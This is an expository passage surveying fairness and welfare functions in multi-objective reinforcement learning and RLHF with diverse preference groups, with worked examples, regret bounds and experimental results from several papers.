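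The power mean includes three of the other welfare functions as special or limiting cases. At p = 1 it is the average, which ranks outcomes the same way as the sum. As p approaches 0 it becomes Nash welfare, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes maximin. The α-fair function, which comes from computer networking, ranks outcomes the same way as the power mean with p = 1 − α. At α = 1 it is the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which gives the same ranking as Nash welfare. Network engineers call this case proportional fairness.

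Generalised Gini welfare also ranges from the average, when all weights are equal, to maximin, when w₁ = 1. If each weight is vastly larger than the next, the result is *leximin*, which compares the worst-off parties first, then breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third. No choice of weights gives Nash welfare. The function is equity-respecting and efficient when the weights are positive and strictly decreasing.

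Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the two-party returns (10, 0) and (4, 4) to argue against equal-weight sums, and train their agents on Nash welfare instead. The sum prefers (10, 0), while maximin and Nash welfare prefer (4, 4). Generalised Gini welfare prefers (4, 4) only if 10(1 − w₁) is less than 4, so w₁, the weight on the worst-off party, must exceed 0.6. The power mean prefers (4, 4) only if its exponent p is below about 0.76.

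A generalised Gini function with w₁ = 0.55 therefore meets all three requirements and still scores (10, 0) above (4, 4), by 4.5 to 4. This is consistent with the Pigou–Dalton principle, which covers only transfers that keep the total the same. Moving from (10, 0) to (4, 4) takes 6 from one party and gives the other only 4. The requirements don't specify how much total return the agent may give up for equality, so the designer sets that by choosing w₁, p or α.

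### Four axioms that single out Nash welfare

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, tried to narrow the choice. They proposed four axioms for any score W and worked out which scores satisfy them all:

1. *Pareto optimality*: this is the same requirement as efficiency.
2. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality*: only the ratios between the parties' returns under two policies may affect how those policies rank. If policies A and B give every party returns in the same ratio as policies C and D do, perhaps with different reward functions, then A must beat B exactly when C beats D.
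3. *Anonymity*: relabelling the parties must not change the score.
4. *Continuity*: if a policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must score the same as it does. The mixture averages how often the two policies take each action in each state.

If every state offers at least four actions, any score that satisfies all four axioms ranks policies exactly as Nash welfare does.

A case with two parties shows why. Going from (1, 2) to (2, 1) doubles one party's return and halves the other's, and anonymity makes these outcomes tie. By the ratio axiom, every other change that doubles one return and halves the other must also leave the score unchanged, so (3, 8) ties with (6, 4). The same argument works for any factor, so all outcomes with the same product tie, and Pareto optimality ranks higher products above lower ones. Mandal and Gan's proof covers any number of parties and uses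 continuity to build a numerical score from the ranking.

Maximin fails Pareto optimality because it ranks (1, 1) and (1, 2) equally. It also fails the ratio axiom, as does generalised Gini welfare under every choice of weights. Mandal and Gan's counterexample, scaled up to whole numbers, has one policy with returns (4, 4) and another with (6, 3). Multiplying the second party's rewards by four changes these to (4, 16) and (6, 12) without changing the ratios. Maximin ranks the first policy higher before the change and the second higher after it. Nash welfare ranks the second policy higher both times, with products of 18 against 16 and then 72 against 64. Generalised Gini welfare reverses its ranking in the same direction as maximin if w₁ is above two-thirds, and in the opposite direction if w₁ is below two-thirds. At exactly two-thirds, the policies tie both before and after the change, but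 a different pair of policies shows the failure.

The case for Nash welfare therefore depends on the ratio axiom, which is open to doubt. If the returns are hours of free time, the second party is as badly off as the first at (4, 4) but has four times as much at (4, 16). Someone could reasonably protect the second party's hours at (4, 4) but not at (4, 16), but the axiom rules this out.

The axiom also means that doubling a party's return counts the same whether the return is small or large. Under Nash welfare, halving a poor party's return is an improvement if it more than doubles a rich party's. For example, Nash welfare ranks (1, 100) above (9, 11), because the products are 100 and 99. Anyone who finds this ranking unacceptable has a reason to reject the axiom.

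Nash welfare violates Pareto optimality when one party gets 0, because the product is then 0 however much the others receive. For example, (0, 4) and (0, 9) tie. The uniqueness argument works only for positive returns. Some designers want a single zero to make the whole score zero. *GTAlign* (2025) scores a language model's replies by √(UL), where U is the user's welfare and L is a welfare score for the model, partly for this reason.

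### A guarantee for each party, and the cost of learning

Nash welfare gives each party some protection. Mandal and Gan proved that if some policy gives everyone a positive return, the policy with the highest Nash welfare gives each of the n parties at least 1/n of what it would get under the maximin policy.

The proof is short. Let V_i\* be party i's return under the best Nash policy and V_i its return under some other policy. If the agent runs the other policy a small fraction of the time, the logarithm of the product changes in proportion to the sum of (V_i − V_i\*)/V_i\*, which adds up the parties' percentage gains and losses. At the optimum no such change can help, so

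V₁/V₁\* + … + V_n/V_n\* ≤ n

None of these ratios is negative, so none can exceed n. The other policy can be any policy, which makes the result stronger than the theorem. Each party therefore gets at least 1/n of what it would get under its preferred policy.

Maximizing Nash welfare guarantees each party at least 1/n of its maximin return, where n is the number of parties. This guarantee is weak when n is large, and Mandal and Gan show that a party can receive almost exactly that minimum. Suppose there are ten parties and two actions. One action gives everybody 0.01, and the other gives nine parties 1 and the tenth almost nothing. The maximin policy always chooses the equal action. The best Nash policy chooses the unequal one about 90% of the time, so the tenth party's average return falls from 0.01 to 0.001 while the others' rises from 0.01 to about 0.9. Many people would accept that trade,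 although the tenth party loses nine-tenths of an already small return.

Mandal and Gan also bounded the regret of an agent that starts without knowing the transition probabilities. Before each episode, their algorithm considers all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data so far, and runs the policy with the highest welfare under the most favourable of them. The policy does well unless this choice was too optimistic, in which case the episode supplies data that corrects it. The bounds below, for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, omit constants and logarithmic factors.

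| Objective | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare | nH^(n+1) S√(AT) | n(H/2)^n √(SAT) |
| Maximin | H² S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Generalised Gini | H² S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |

All the upper bounds grow with √T, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. For Nash welfare, both bounds also grow exponentially with the number of parties n, while for the other objectives they don't depend on n.

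Much of that growth comes from the units, because Mandal and Gan measure regret on the product of the returns without taking the n-th root. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each return is at most H and the product can be as large as Hⁿ. With ten steps, that maximum is 100 for two parties and 100,000 for five. Dividing each upper bound by the highest possible score leaves nHS√(AT) for Nash welfare and HS√(AT) for maximin, which differ only by a factor of n. The bounds don't carry over directly to the geometric mean, because it can change steeply when a party's return is close to zero.

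The welfare functions rank differently on computing time. Choosing the optimistic policy takes polynomial time for Nash welfare and maximin. For generalised Gini welfare, Mandal and Gan's method takes n^O(n) time, because it must cover every possible order of the n parties from worst-off to best-off.

Maximin can also be applied to parties who care only about their total return over all T episodes. Being worst-off in one episode then matters less, because a later episode can make up for it. Under this weaker standard, a second algorithm lowers the upper bound by a factor of H, to HS√(AT).

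### Do the returns share a scale?

An old objection to welfare functions is that they require utilities to be comparable across parties. Preferring (4, 4) to (10, 0) makes sense only if a return of 4 is worth as much to one party as to the other. Summing returns requires a unit of return to be worth the same to everyone. Maximin requires the designer to be able to tell who is worst off, and generalised Gini welfare requires both. These assumptions may be reasonable in a traffic system that measures everyone's waiting time in minutes, but they are much less so when one party's reward is a company's profit and another's is a score for patient health.

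Nash welfare partly answers the objection. Multiplying one party's returns by 10 multiplies the product by 10 under every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Fan and colleagues see this as a practical advantage because designers don't have to tune the relative scales of the rewards.

Nash welfare, the product of the returns, requires a meaningful zero. It ranks (4, 4) above (10, 1), by 16 to 10. If the designer adds 5 to every return, the outcomes become (9, 9) and (15, 6), and the second now ranks higher, by 90 to 81. The larger the constant, the more closely the ranking resembles that of the sum. In bargaining theory, where Nash welfare originated, zero is what a party gets if negotiations fail. A reward function often has no such reference point, and a designer who adds a constant just to keep returns positive also changes how much inequality the agent will accept.

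Adding the same constant to everyone's returns doesn't change how the sum, maximin or generalised Gini welfare ranks policies. If each party has its own unknown constant, only the sum's ranking is unaffected, because the constants add the same total to every policy's score. The choice of welfare function therefore depends partly on what the designer can measure. Nash welfare suits returns that have a known zero, even without a common unit, while the sum requires only a common unit.

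### Language models and people who disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used method for training language models on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and a program fits a *reward model* r that predicts their choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

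The language model then learns to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and an episode usually has one step.

If all raters share one reward model, the fitting procedure settles their disagreements by a rule nobody chose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors, which reflect an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. Half the raters value responses A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half value them at 0, ½ and 1. Every comparison is a tie in the pooled data, so a single reward model can't identify B as the compromise. With a separate reward model for each half, Nash welfare and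 maximin both choose B, but the sum still ties because every response totals 1.

According to Zhong and colleagues, Bakker and colleagues (2022) used the power-mean family of welfare functions to fine-tune language models towards statements that people with different views could accept. Two lines of work from early 2024 then made the welfare function part of RLHF itself.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that a single reward model must fall short for a group with distinctive preferences. Their lower bound on the shortfall rises as the group's share of the raters falls. Their alternative sorts raters into groups by assigning each rater to the reward model that best explains that person's choices, refitting the models, and repeating until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model on a maximin objective, at each step finding the group with the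 lowest average reward and updating the language model to raise that group's reward. *MPO* (2025) describes this as a generalisation of weighted-sum training, since the lowest group's reward equals the lowest weighted sum that any choice of weights can give.

Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with conflicting tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, its accuracy on the second group fell to 42%, worse than guessing. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the original model's, judging by each group's tastes. With a ten-to-one majority, the model trained on a single reward won 55% of comparisons by the majority's tastes and 45% by the minority's. Maximin training raised these to 57.5%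 for the majority and 60% for the minority. Two other pairs of groups showed the same pattern. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the minority gained about 10 points or more in all three cases.

Zhong and colleagues worked on the theory. Their method learns a separate reward for each party but assumes that all the rewards depend on a few shared features. It then scores each policy under the least favourable rewards that are consistent with the data, so that the agent doesn't rely on lucky estimates. With M parties, n comparisons from each, d features and r shared dimensions, the error in a party's reward is at most about

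√((r² + dr²/M)/n)

again leaving out constants and logarithms. Learning each party's reward alone gives √(d/n). With 1,000 features, 3 shared dimensions and 100 parties, each party needs to supply only about a tenth as many comparisons. A similar bound applies to the shortfall in Nash welfare, and the method also covers the utilitarian and maximin objectives.

The comparability problem is especially awkward here. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences in reward, so comparisons don't determine anyone's zero point. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to keep all the rewards positive, and acknowledge that a different constant may change which policy is best. Similarly, under maximin, adding a constant to one group's reward model can change which group looks worst off, even though the model's predictions stay the same. The scale is also doubtful as a measure of welfare. A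 group whose members choose consistently gets larger reward differences than one whose members choose erratically, even if both care equally.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by comparing each group only with itself. Its guarantees compare a group's welfare with what that group would get from the best random mixture of responses the system could offer it.

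### Newer results on small and badly served groups

Maximin protects a group only if the program has an accurate estimate of what the group wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tests MaxMin-RLHF when the worst-off group also supplies very little data. The paper's method keeps the maximin objective but passes all the data through a shared layer of the reward model and learns only the final weights separately for each group.

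In one task, writing film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority wanted reviews that were positive and, to a lesser extent, short. In the other, school mathematics, both groups cared somewhat about correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority detailed, step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score, from 0 to 1.

| Minority share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
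|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A maximin policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics. Both methods scored much lower because they had to estimate what people wanted. In both tasks, sharing data helped most when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less. In mathematics, separate reward models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, presumably because there was then enough minority data to learn a difference that the shared layer blurred. MaxMin's mathematics score was lower at 5% than at 1%, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

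Another weakness of maximin is that each update uses only one group's reward. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) uses every group's reward but gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. The program keeps a running average h of each group's score and sets its weight in proportion to exp((1 − h)/0.1). If two groups have averages of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are about 27% and 73%. When the scores are almost equal, the program switches to a plain average. The preference data stay with the groups, which send back only their rewards.

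APPA was tested on three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, trained to reproduce how different countries, or groups of Americans, answer survey questions. Compared with averaging the groups' rewards, APPA raised the worst-served group's score by up to 28%. On the international questions, its average score across countries was 0.82 to 0.86, depending on the model, and its lowest score for any country was 0.81 to 0.84.

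On those questions, APPA also gave the worst-served country a higher score than training on the minimum did. No policy has a higher minimum than the true maximin policy, so training on the minimum must have failed to find that policy. This is a flaw in the training procedure, not in maximin as a standard of fairness. But for the smallest model on the American questions, training on the minimum gave a higher average than APPA did (0.823 against 0.780). When a larger model had to rank answers to the American questions, training on the minimum gave the worst-served group slightly more (0.294 against 0.285) but a much lower average (0.434 against 0.499). The "true" answers in these tests were another model's predictions of the survey results, and multiple-choice questions are far simpler than open conversation.

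Another approach is to collect better data. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies a welfare function to the quality of the feedback on different kinds of people, and uses it to decide whose preferences to ask about next. Such methods require information about who gave each answer. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, that information is often missing, and even finding the single policy with the highest average reward across different types of people may require it.

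People may also answer strategically. Zhong and colleagues assume honest feedback, but they report a later finding by Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025) that methods like theirs can reward people for misreporting their preferences. Under maximin, for example, a group could gain influence by appearing worse served than it is. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which the system follows the preferences of one randomly chosen participant, so nobody gains by lying. In Zhong and colleagues' example, this rule would choose A half the time and C half the time, and never the compromise B.

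## Finding a policy that maximises welfare

A welfare function scores one list of returns, one for each party, but chance in the environment or the policy can make these returns vary between episodes. A designer can average each party's return over episodes and score the averages, or score each episode separately and average the scores. This choice can change which policy is best. It also determines whether the agent needs a memory and how much computation it takes to find the best policy.

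### Averaging before or after scoring

Let G be the list of users' returns from one episode, and W the welfare function. The *welfare of expected returns* is W(E[G]), and *expected welfare* is E[W(G)]. Fan and colleagues show the difference with two policies that serve two users. One produces returns of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. The other always produces slightly less than (0.5, 0.5), for instance (0.49, 0.49). Under Nash welfare, the random policy's average returns of (0.5, 0.5) score 0.5, which beats the steady policy's 0.49. But every episode of the random policy leaves one user with nothing and scores 0, so its expected welfare is 0, far below the steady policy's 0.49.

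Expected welfare can never exceed the welfare of expected returns if W is concave. A function is concave if a mixture of two outcomes x and y always scores at least as much as the same mixture of their scores:

W(qx + (1 − q)y) ≥ qW(x) + (1 − q)W(y), for 0 ≤ q ≤ 1

Suppose a policy produces x with probability q and y otherwise. The left side is then its welfare of expected returns, and the right side is its expected welfare. If there is a third possible outcome, the same step applies to that outcome and the average of the other two, and so on for any number. The general result is Jensen's inequality:

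E[W(G)] ≤ W(E[G])

The sum, maximin, generalised Gini welfare, the geometric mean and the other power means with p ≤ 1 are all concave. For the sum, the welfare of the expected returns always equals the expected welfare of the returns, so the order of averaging matters only to designers who care about inequality.

Two welfare functions that rank every list of returns the same way can still rank policies differently by expected welfare, though not by the welfare of expected returns. The product and the geometric mean, both forms of Nash welfare, are an example. If one policy always returns (6, 6) and another returns (1, 1) or (9, 9) with equal probability, the expected geometric mean is higher for the first policy (6 against 5), but the expected product is higher for the second (41 against 36). A designer who wants to maximise expected Nash welfare therefore has to specify which form they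 mean.

Fan and colleagues prefer expected welfare because it doesn't count a policy as fair when every episode is unfair. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025) agree in *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return*, and give an example that shows a drawback. In a numerical version of their example, one policy always gives two users returns of (10, 10), and another gives them (0, 20) or (20, 2) with equal probability. The risky policy's averages are (10, 11), so on average one user gains and neither loses, but its expected Nash welfare is only about 3.2, compared with 10 for the steady policy. Chouaki and colleagues consider the steady policy fairer, and accept that Nash welfare applied this way violates Pareto optimality in expected returns.

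*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues the opposite, that only the welfare of expected returns properly guarantees fair treatment. Allocating an indivisible good supports this view. If a hospital has one kidney and two patients, every episode ends in (1, 0) or (0, 1). A fair lottery and a rule that always picks the same patient then have the same expected welfare under any welfare function that ignores which patient gets the kidney, but the welfare of expected returns favours the lottery. Expected welfare is more useful when the agent could have balanced the outcome within the episode but failed to.

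### Why the best policy depends on where it starts

An agent doesn't need memory to maximise the welfare of expected returns. Siddique and colleagues proved in 2020 that there is always an optimal policy that is *stationary*, meaning its action probabilities depend only on the current state. This is because expected returns depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Suppose an agent with memory takes one action on 70% of its discounted visits to a state and another on 30%. An agent without memory can choose between them at random with those probabilities. If it matches the first agent this way in every state, it gets the same expected returns.

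The policy may have to randomise, though. If one action always gives the two parties rewards of (1, 0) and another always gives (0, 1), a stationary policy that doesn't randomise leaves one party with nothing. An ordinary MDP with a single reward, by contrast, always has an optimal deterministic policy.

The best policy can also depend on the starting state. Siddique and colleagues show this with three states and generalised Gini weights of 5/9 and 4/9. The best policy from the first state goes "up" when it reaches the second, but an agent that starts in the second state does better going "down". *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) gives another three-state example, which is easy to work through with maximin welfare and a discount factor of 0.9.

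In the main state, the agent serves group 1 or group 2 at each step. The chosen group receives a reward of 1, and the agent stays in the main state. The discounted rewards add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so an agent that serves group 1 with probability p produces expected returns of (10p, 10 − 10p). The best choice is p = 1/2, which gives each group an expected return of 5.

Now suppose the agent starts in a state that gives group 1 a reward of 3 and then leads to the main state. The expected returns become (3 + 9p, 9 − 9p). They are equal at p = 1/3, which gives each group 6. If the agent instead starts in the third state, which gives the 3 to group 2, the best choice is p = 2/3. The agent has the same options in the main state in both cases, but its best policy there depends on how it arrived. If the initial reward were 9 or more, the agent would serve the other group at every step,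 and above 9 even this would not make the returns equal.

This breaks the *Bellman principle*, which most reinforcement learning relies on. Under this principle, the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from the state the agent has reached, so an algorithm can solve a long problem one step at a time. In the example, an agent that began with group 1's head start and then replanned in the main state would switch from p = 1/3 to p = 1/2. The groups would end up with 7.5 and 4.5, leaving the worse-off group with a quarter less than under the original plan. Decision theorists call this change of plan *dynamic inconsistency*.

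Standard algorithms can fail as a result. *Policy iteration* works out the returns of the current policy, finds the action probabilities that would be best if those returns followed, and repeats. If the current policy always serves group 1, its returns from the main state are (10, 0). Serving group 2 for one step then looks best, since it gives (9, 1), so the algorithm switches to always serving group 2. It switches back on the next round and keeps alternating without ever trying p = 1/2.

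A planner that knows the transition probabilities can avoid the difficulty by solving for all the visit frequencies at once. Cousins and colleagues write d(s,a) for the discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s, and p(s) for the probability of starting in s. With g groups, the problem is to maximise

W(Σ d(s,a)R₁(s,a), …, Σ d(s,a)R_g(s,a))

subject to a balance condition for every state s:

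Σₐ d(s,a) = p(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′,a′) d(s′,a′)

The condition requires discounted visits to a state to equal the chance of starting there plus discounted arrivals. In each state, the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to d(s,a). In the example with group 1's head start, the solution serves group 1 for 3 discounted steps and group 2 for 6. When W is concave and doesn't change too steeply, an algorithm can find a policy within any chosen error of the optimum in polynomial time.

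The welfare-maximising policy no longer depends on the starting state if the designer averages rewards over an unlimited future instead of discounting them, because a one-off head start doesn't affect that average. Siddique and colleagues proved this for MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it eventually leaves for good. They also bounded the loss from training with discounted rewards when the aim is a high long-run average. The bound shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1, and it is larger when the process takes longer to reach its long-run behaviour.

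### Three deep-learning algorithms

Large problems have too many states for the planning method above, and the agent usually doesn't know the transition probabilities. Siddique and colleagues therefore adapted three common neural-network algorithms to maximise generalised Gini welfare.

*DQN* trains a network to estimate Q-values, and the adapted version estimates one per user for each action. After each step with rewards r, it moves its estimate towards r + γQ(s′,a\*), where a\* is the next action that gives r + γQ(s′,a′) the highest welfare score. The algorithm scores each next state that occurs, but it should average over the possible next states before scoring. By Jensen's inequality, it therefore maximises a lower bound on the intended objective. It also learns a deterministic policy, which may not maximise welfare.

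*A2C* and *PPO* adjust action probabilities directly, by estimating the *gradient*, the direction of change that raises the return fastest. With several users there is a gradient for each, and the adapted algorithms follow a weighted sum of them:

gradient of welfare = w₁ × (gradient for the worst-off user) + w₂ × (gradient for the next) + …

Some methods re-sort the users as the estimated returns change, so that the user with the lowest estimated return gets the largest weight. These methods aim to maximise the welfare of the expected returns directly, and they allow random policies.

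Siddique and colleagues tested the algorithms on protecting sea otters and abalone, on traffic lights at a junction with four approach roads, and on sharing bandwidth among 16 computers in a data centre. Each user's weight was half that of the next worse-off user. In all three problems, each adapted algorithm had a higher welfare score than its standard version, and returns varied less between users. However, the adapted algorithms had a lower total in the species problem and longer average waits at the junction. The adapted DQN did well with two species but did worse than the adapted PPO at the junction, possibly because fairness there requires a random policy. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.99999 made almost no difference to PPO at the junction.

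This is early evidence that the approach works, but it is weak because the agents were scored on the measure they were trained on. Later results are less consistent. In a 2026 test with four crops, described below, the adapted PPO raised the harvest of the worst-off crop from almost nothing to 52, while the adapted DQN and A2C left it at 0.05 and 0.00.

### How much exploration does a fair learner need?

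If the best policy is random and depends on the starting state, a single action can't be right or wrong. In the main state of the earlier example, serving group 1 once is consistent with p = 1/2, p = 1/3 or p = 2/3. An agent that learns by exploring therefore can't be judged in the usual way, by counting its mistakes or adding up its regret action by action.

Cousins and colleagues therefore judge whole policies. At each step, their learner must either explore or announce a policy. With high probability, every announced policy must give expected returns whose welfare is within ε of the best possible from the current state, and the total number of exploratory actions must stay below a fixed limit. After each announcement, an adversary may move the agent to any state. The adversary may also change the welfare function at every step, to represent a society whose idea of fairness changes.

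Their algorithm, E⁴, extends a classic one called E³ ("explicit explore or exploit"). It sorts states into three kinds and behaves differently in each:

1. In a state it hasn't tried often enough, it takes the action it has tried least.
2. In a familiar state from which it has a reasonable chance of reaching an unfamiliar one soon, it heads there.
3. In any other familiar state, it announces the policy with the highest welfare according to the model it has learned.

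With S states, A actions, a largest reward of R and a welfare function whose steepness is at most λ, the number of exploratory actions is at most about

S²A (λR / (ε(1 − γ)²))³

leaving out constants and logarithms. The number of groups enters only through a logarithm, so serving a thousand groups takes little more exploration than serving ten. The discount factor matters far more. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by more than a million. The guarantee covers maximin and generalised Gini welfare but not Nash welfare, which is too steep near zero.

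A fair learner has to explore more than the groups would if each explored for itself. Suppose three actions give two groups rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2/3, 2/3). A learner working for either group alone soon stops trying the third action, although it is the best one under maximin. Exploration can also harm some groups more than others, and Cousins and colleagues recommend monitoring this harm because their guarantee doesn't limit it.

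### Why expected welfare requires a memory

To do well in every episode, an agent has to know who is behind in the current one. Fan and colleagues give an example with n users. First, one user chosen at random receives a reward of 1. The agent then reaches the same state whichever user that was, and must pick one user to leave out while each of the others receives 1. If it remembers who was rewarded first and leaves that user out, everyone finishes with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. Without memory, it picks the right user with probability 1/n, and any other choice leaves someone with 0, which makes Nash welfare 0. With ten users, its expected welfare is therefore 0.1.

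This failure does not show up in the welfare of expected returns. An agent that leaves out a random user gives each user an expected 1/n from the first step and 1 − 1/n from the second, which adds up to 1. It therefore scores the same as the agent with a memory, although with ten users, nine out of ten of its episodes leave someone with nothing.

Alamdari and colleagues, in *Remembering to Be Fair* (2024), call this kind of fairness *non-Markovian* because it depends on history as well as the current state. Kumar and Yeoh, in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2026), report that Alamdari and colleagues study fair allocation over different time horizons and train agents on constructed, counterfactual experiences as well as real ones. The constructed experiences help because memory multiplies the number of situations an agent has to learn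 about. An action affects the environment in the same way whatever users have received so far, so a program can reuse one real step with many imagined histories.

### Expected Nash welfare is hard even to approximate

Maximising expected Nash welfare is still hard when the policy can use memory. Fan and colleagues proved this by showing that any good algorithm for it would also solve a problem already known to be hard, dividing indivisible goods. In that problem, there are m items and n users, and user i values item j at u_ij. The task is to divide the items so that the Nash welfare of the users' totals is as high as possible.

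To turn this into an MDP, we can have the agent pass through m states, one for each item. In state j, action i gives item j to user i, with a reward of u_ij for that user and 0 for everyone else. Transitions and rewards are deterministic, so each episode corresponds to one division of the items and has the same Nash welfare. Randomising can't improve on the best division, because a randomised policy's expected welfare is an average over divisions. A policy within 1% of the best expected welfare would therefore yield at least one division within 1% of the best. But no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best division beyond some fixed accuracy unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

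This result does not apply to the welfare of expected returns, because an agent can split an item by lottery. If two items are worth 5 and 3 to each of two users, a fair coin toss for the more valuable item gives each user an expected 4, even though every episode ends with 5 for one and 3 for the other. Because these expected shares can vary smoothly, the search through separate combinations becomes the convex problem that Cousins and colleagues solve.

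### Welfare Q-learning

Since an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist, Fan and colleagues proposed a practical one. Welfare Q-learning stores a table with a list of estimated future returns, one for each user, for every state and action. It also keeps a running total of what each user has received in the current episode. After c steps, with a running total of T, it does the following:

1. With a small probability it takes a random action. Otherwise it takes the action a with the highest value of W(T + γᶜQ(s,a)), which combines past rewards with estimated future ones.
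2. It observes the rewards r and the next state s′.
3. It finds the action a\* that has the highest W(γQ(s′,a\*)) in the next state, looking only at the future.
4. It moves the stored list Q(s,a) a fraction of the way towards r + γQ(s′,a\*).
5. It adds γᶜr to the running total and returns to step 1.

Steps 1 and 3 can select different actions. Suppose two users have received (0, 10) so far, and the next state offers future returns of (4, 4) or (9, 1), ignoring discounting. Step 3 selects (4, 4), which has the higher product, 16 against 9, so the table records (4, 4) as the value of the next state. When the agent reaches that state, it compares the totals (4, 14) and (9, 11), whose products are 56 and 99, and takes (9, 1). The table therefore omits the effect of past rewards on the agent's choices. Fan and colleagues treat the stored values as rough estimates of what is achievable, with no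 guarantee that the resulting policy is optimal.

Their proof that the table always converges has a gap. It assumes that an update makes two similar tables more similar. Under Nash welfare, one table might list (4.01, 1) and (1, 4) for the two actions in some state, and another (4, 1) and (1, 4.01). No entry differs by more than 0.01, but the update picks (4.01, 1) from the first table and (1, 4.01) from the second, which differ by 3.01. When actions are nearly tied, a tiny change in an estimate can therefore change whom the agent expects to favour, and the proof doesn't rule out endless switching.

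Fan and colleagues tested Welfare Q-learning in two small grid worlds. In one, a taxi carries one passenger at a time on several routes, and each route counts as a user. In the other, an agent collects gold, gems and swords. They compared it with the best weighted sum they could find, with a rotation that serves each user in turn for a fixed time, and with an agent that uses the same table but ignores the running total. Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare in both worlds. In the taxi world, the weighted sum delivered the most passengers but had the lowest Nash welfare, and no weights made the taxi serve every route. Rotation came close to Welfare Q-learning in the taxi world after a search found the best interval, 227 steps, but it did clearly worse at gathering resources. Welfare Q-learning took longer to learn as the number of routes grew.

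The resource test also illustrated that Nash welfare doesn't depend on units. When the researchers raised the reward for a sword to 50, the weighted-sum agent switched from neglecting swords to ignoring gems, while the Nash agent kept collecting about the same mix.

Chouaki and colleagues extend the running total to teams. In their simulation, three agents deliver limited supplies to three types of household, and each agent learns its own policy from what it observes and what the households have received. The team's deliveries were as fair as those of a single controller directing all three agents. Agents that tracked only their own deliveries were as fair as agents that tracked the whole team's, and more efficient.

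### Restoring the Bellman principle, at a price

If the agent treats the running total as part of the state, the Bellman principle holds again. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, write V(s, T, k) for the best expected welfare when the agent is in state s, users have received T so far, and k steps remain. Leaving out discounting,

V(s, T, 0) = W(T)

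V(s, T, k) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′, T + R(s,a), k − 1)

The welfare function is applied only at the end, when the totals are final. Working backwards from there gives the best action for every combination of state, total and time left. Unlike in Welfare Q-learning, the agent plans each step assuming that its later choices will also take the past into account.

The drawback is the number of possible totals. RAVI (reward-aware value iteration), the planning algorithm of Peng and colleagues, rounds each user's total down to a multiple of a step size α. Over H steps with rewards of at most 1, there are about (H/α)ᵈ combinations of totals for d users. With 100 steps and α = 1, that is 10,000 combinations for two users and 10 billion for five. For a smooth welfare function, a small enough α brings the result within any chosen error of the optimum. The running time is polynomial in the number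 of states and actions but exponential in the number of users, which is consistent with the hardness result.

A second algorithm, RAEE (reward-aware explore or exploit), handles unknown environments by extending E³, much as E⁴ does. It takes the least-tried actions until it has an accurate model of part of the environment, then runs RAVI on that part. If the resulting welfare is close enough to the optimum, it stops. Otherwise, it moves towards states outside that part. Its guarantee assumes the optimal welfare is known in advance, which would be unusual in practice. Peng and colleagues tested only the planning part.

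The table shows expected welfare in the taxi world, a 15-by-15 grid with 100-step episodes. "Rotation" is the better of two versions of taking turns between users.

| Users | Nash, RAVI | Nash, Welfare Q-learning | Nash, rotation | Maximin, RAVI | Maximin, Welfare Q-learning | Maximin, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 5.34 | 6.41 | 3.00 | 0.39 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 2.80 | 3.46 | 2.00 | 0.09 | 2.03 |
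| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 1.12 | 1.70 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
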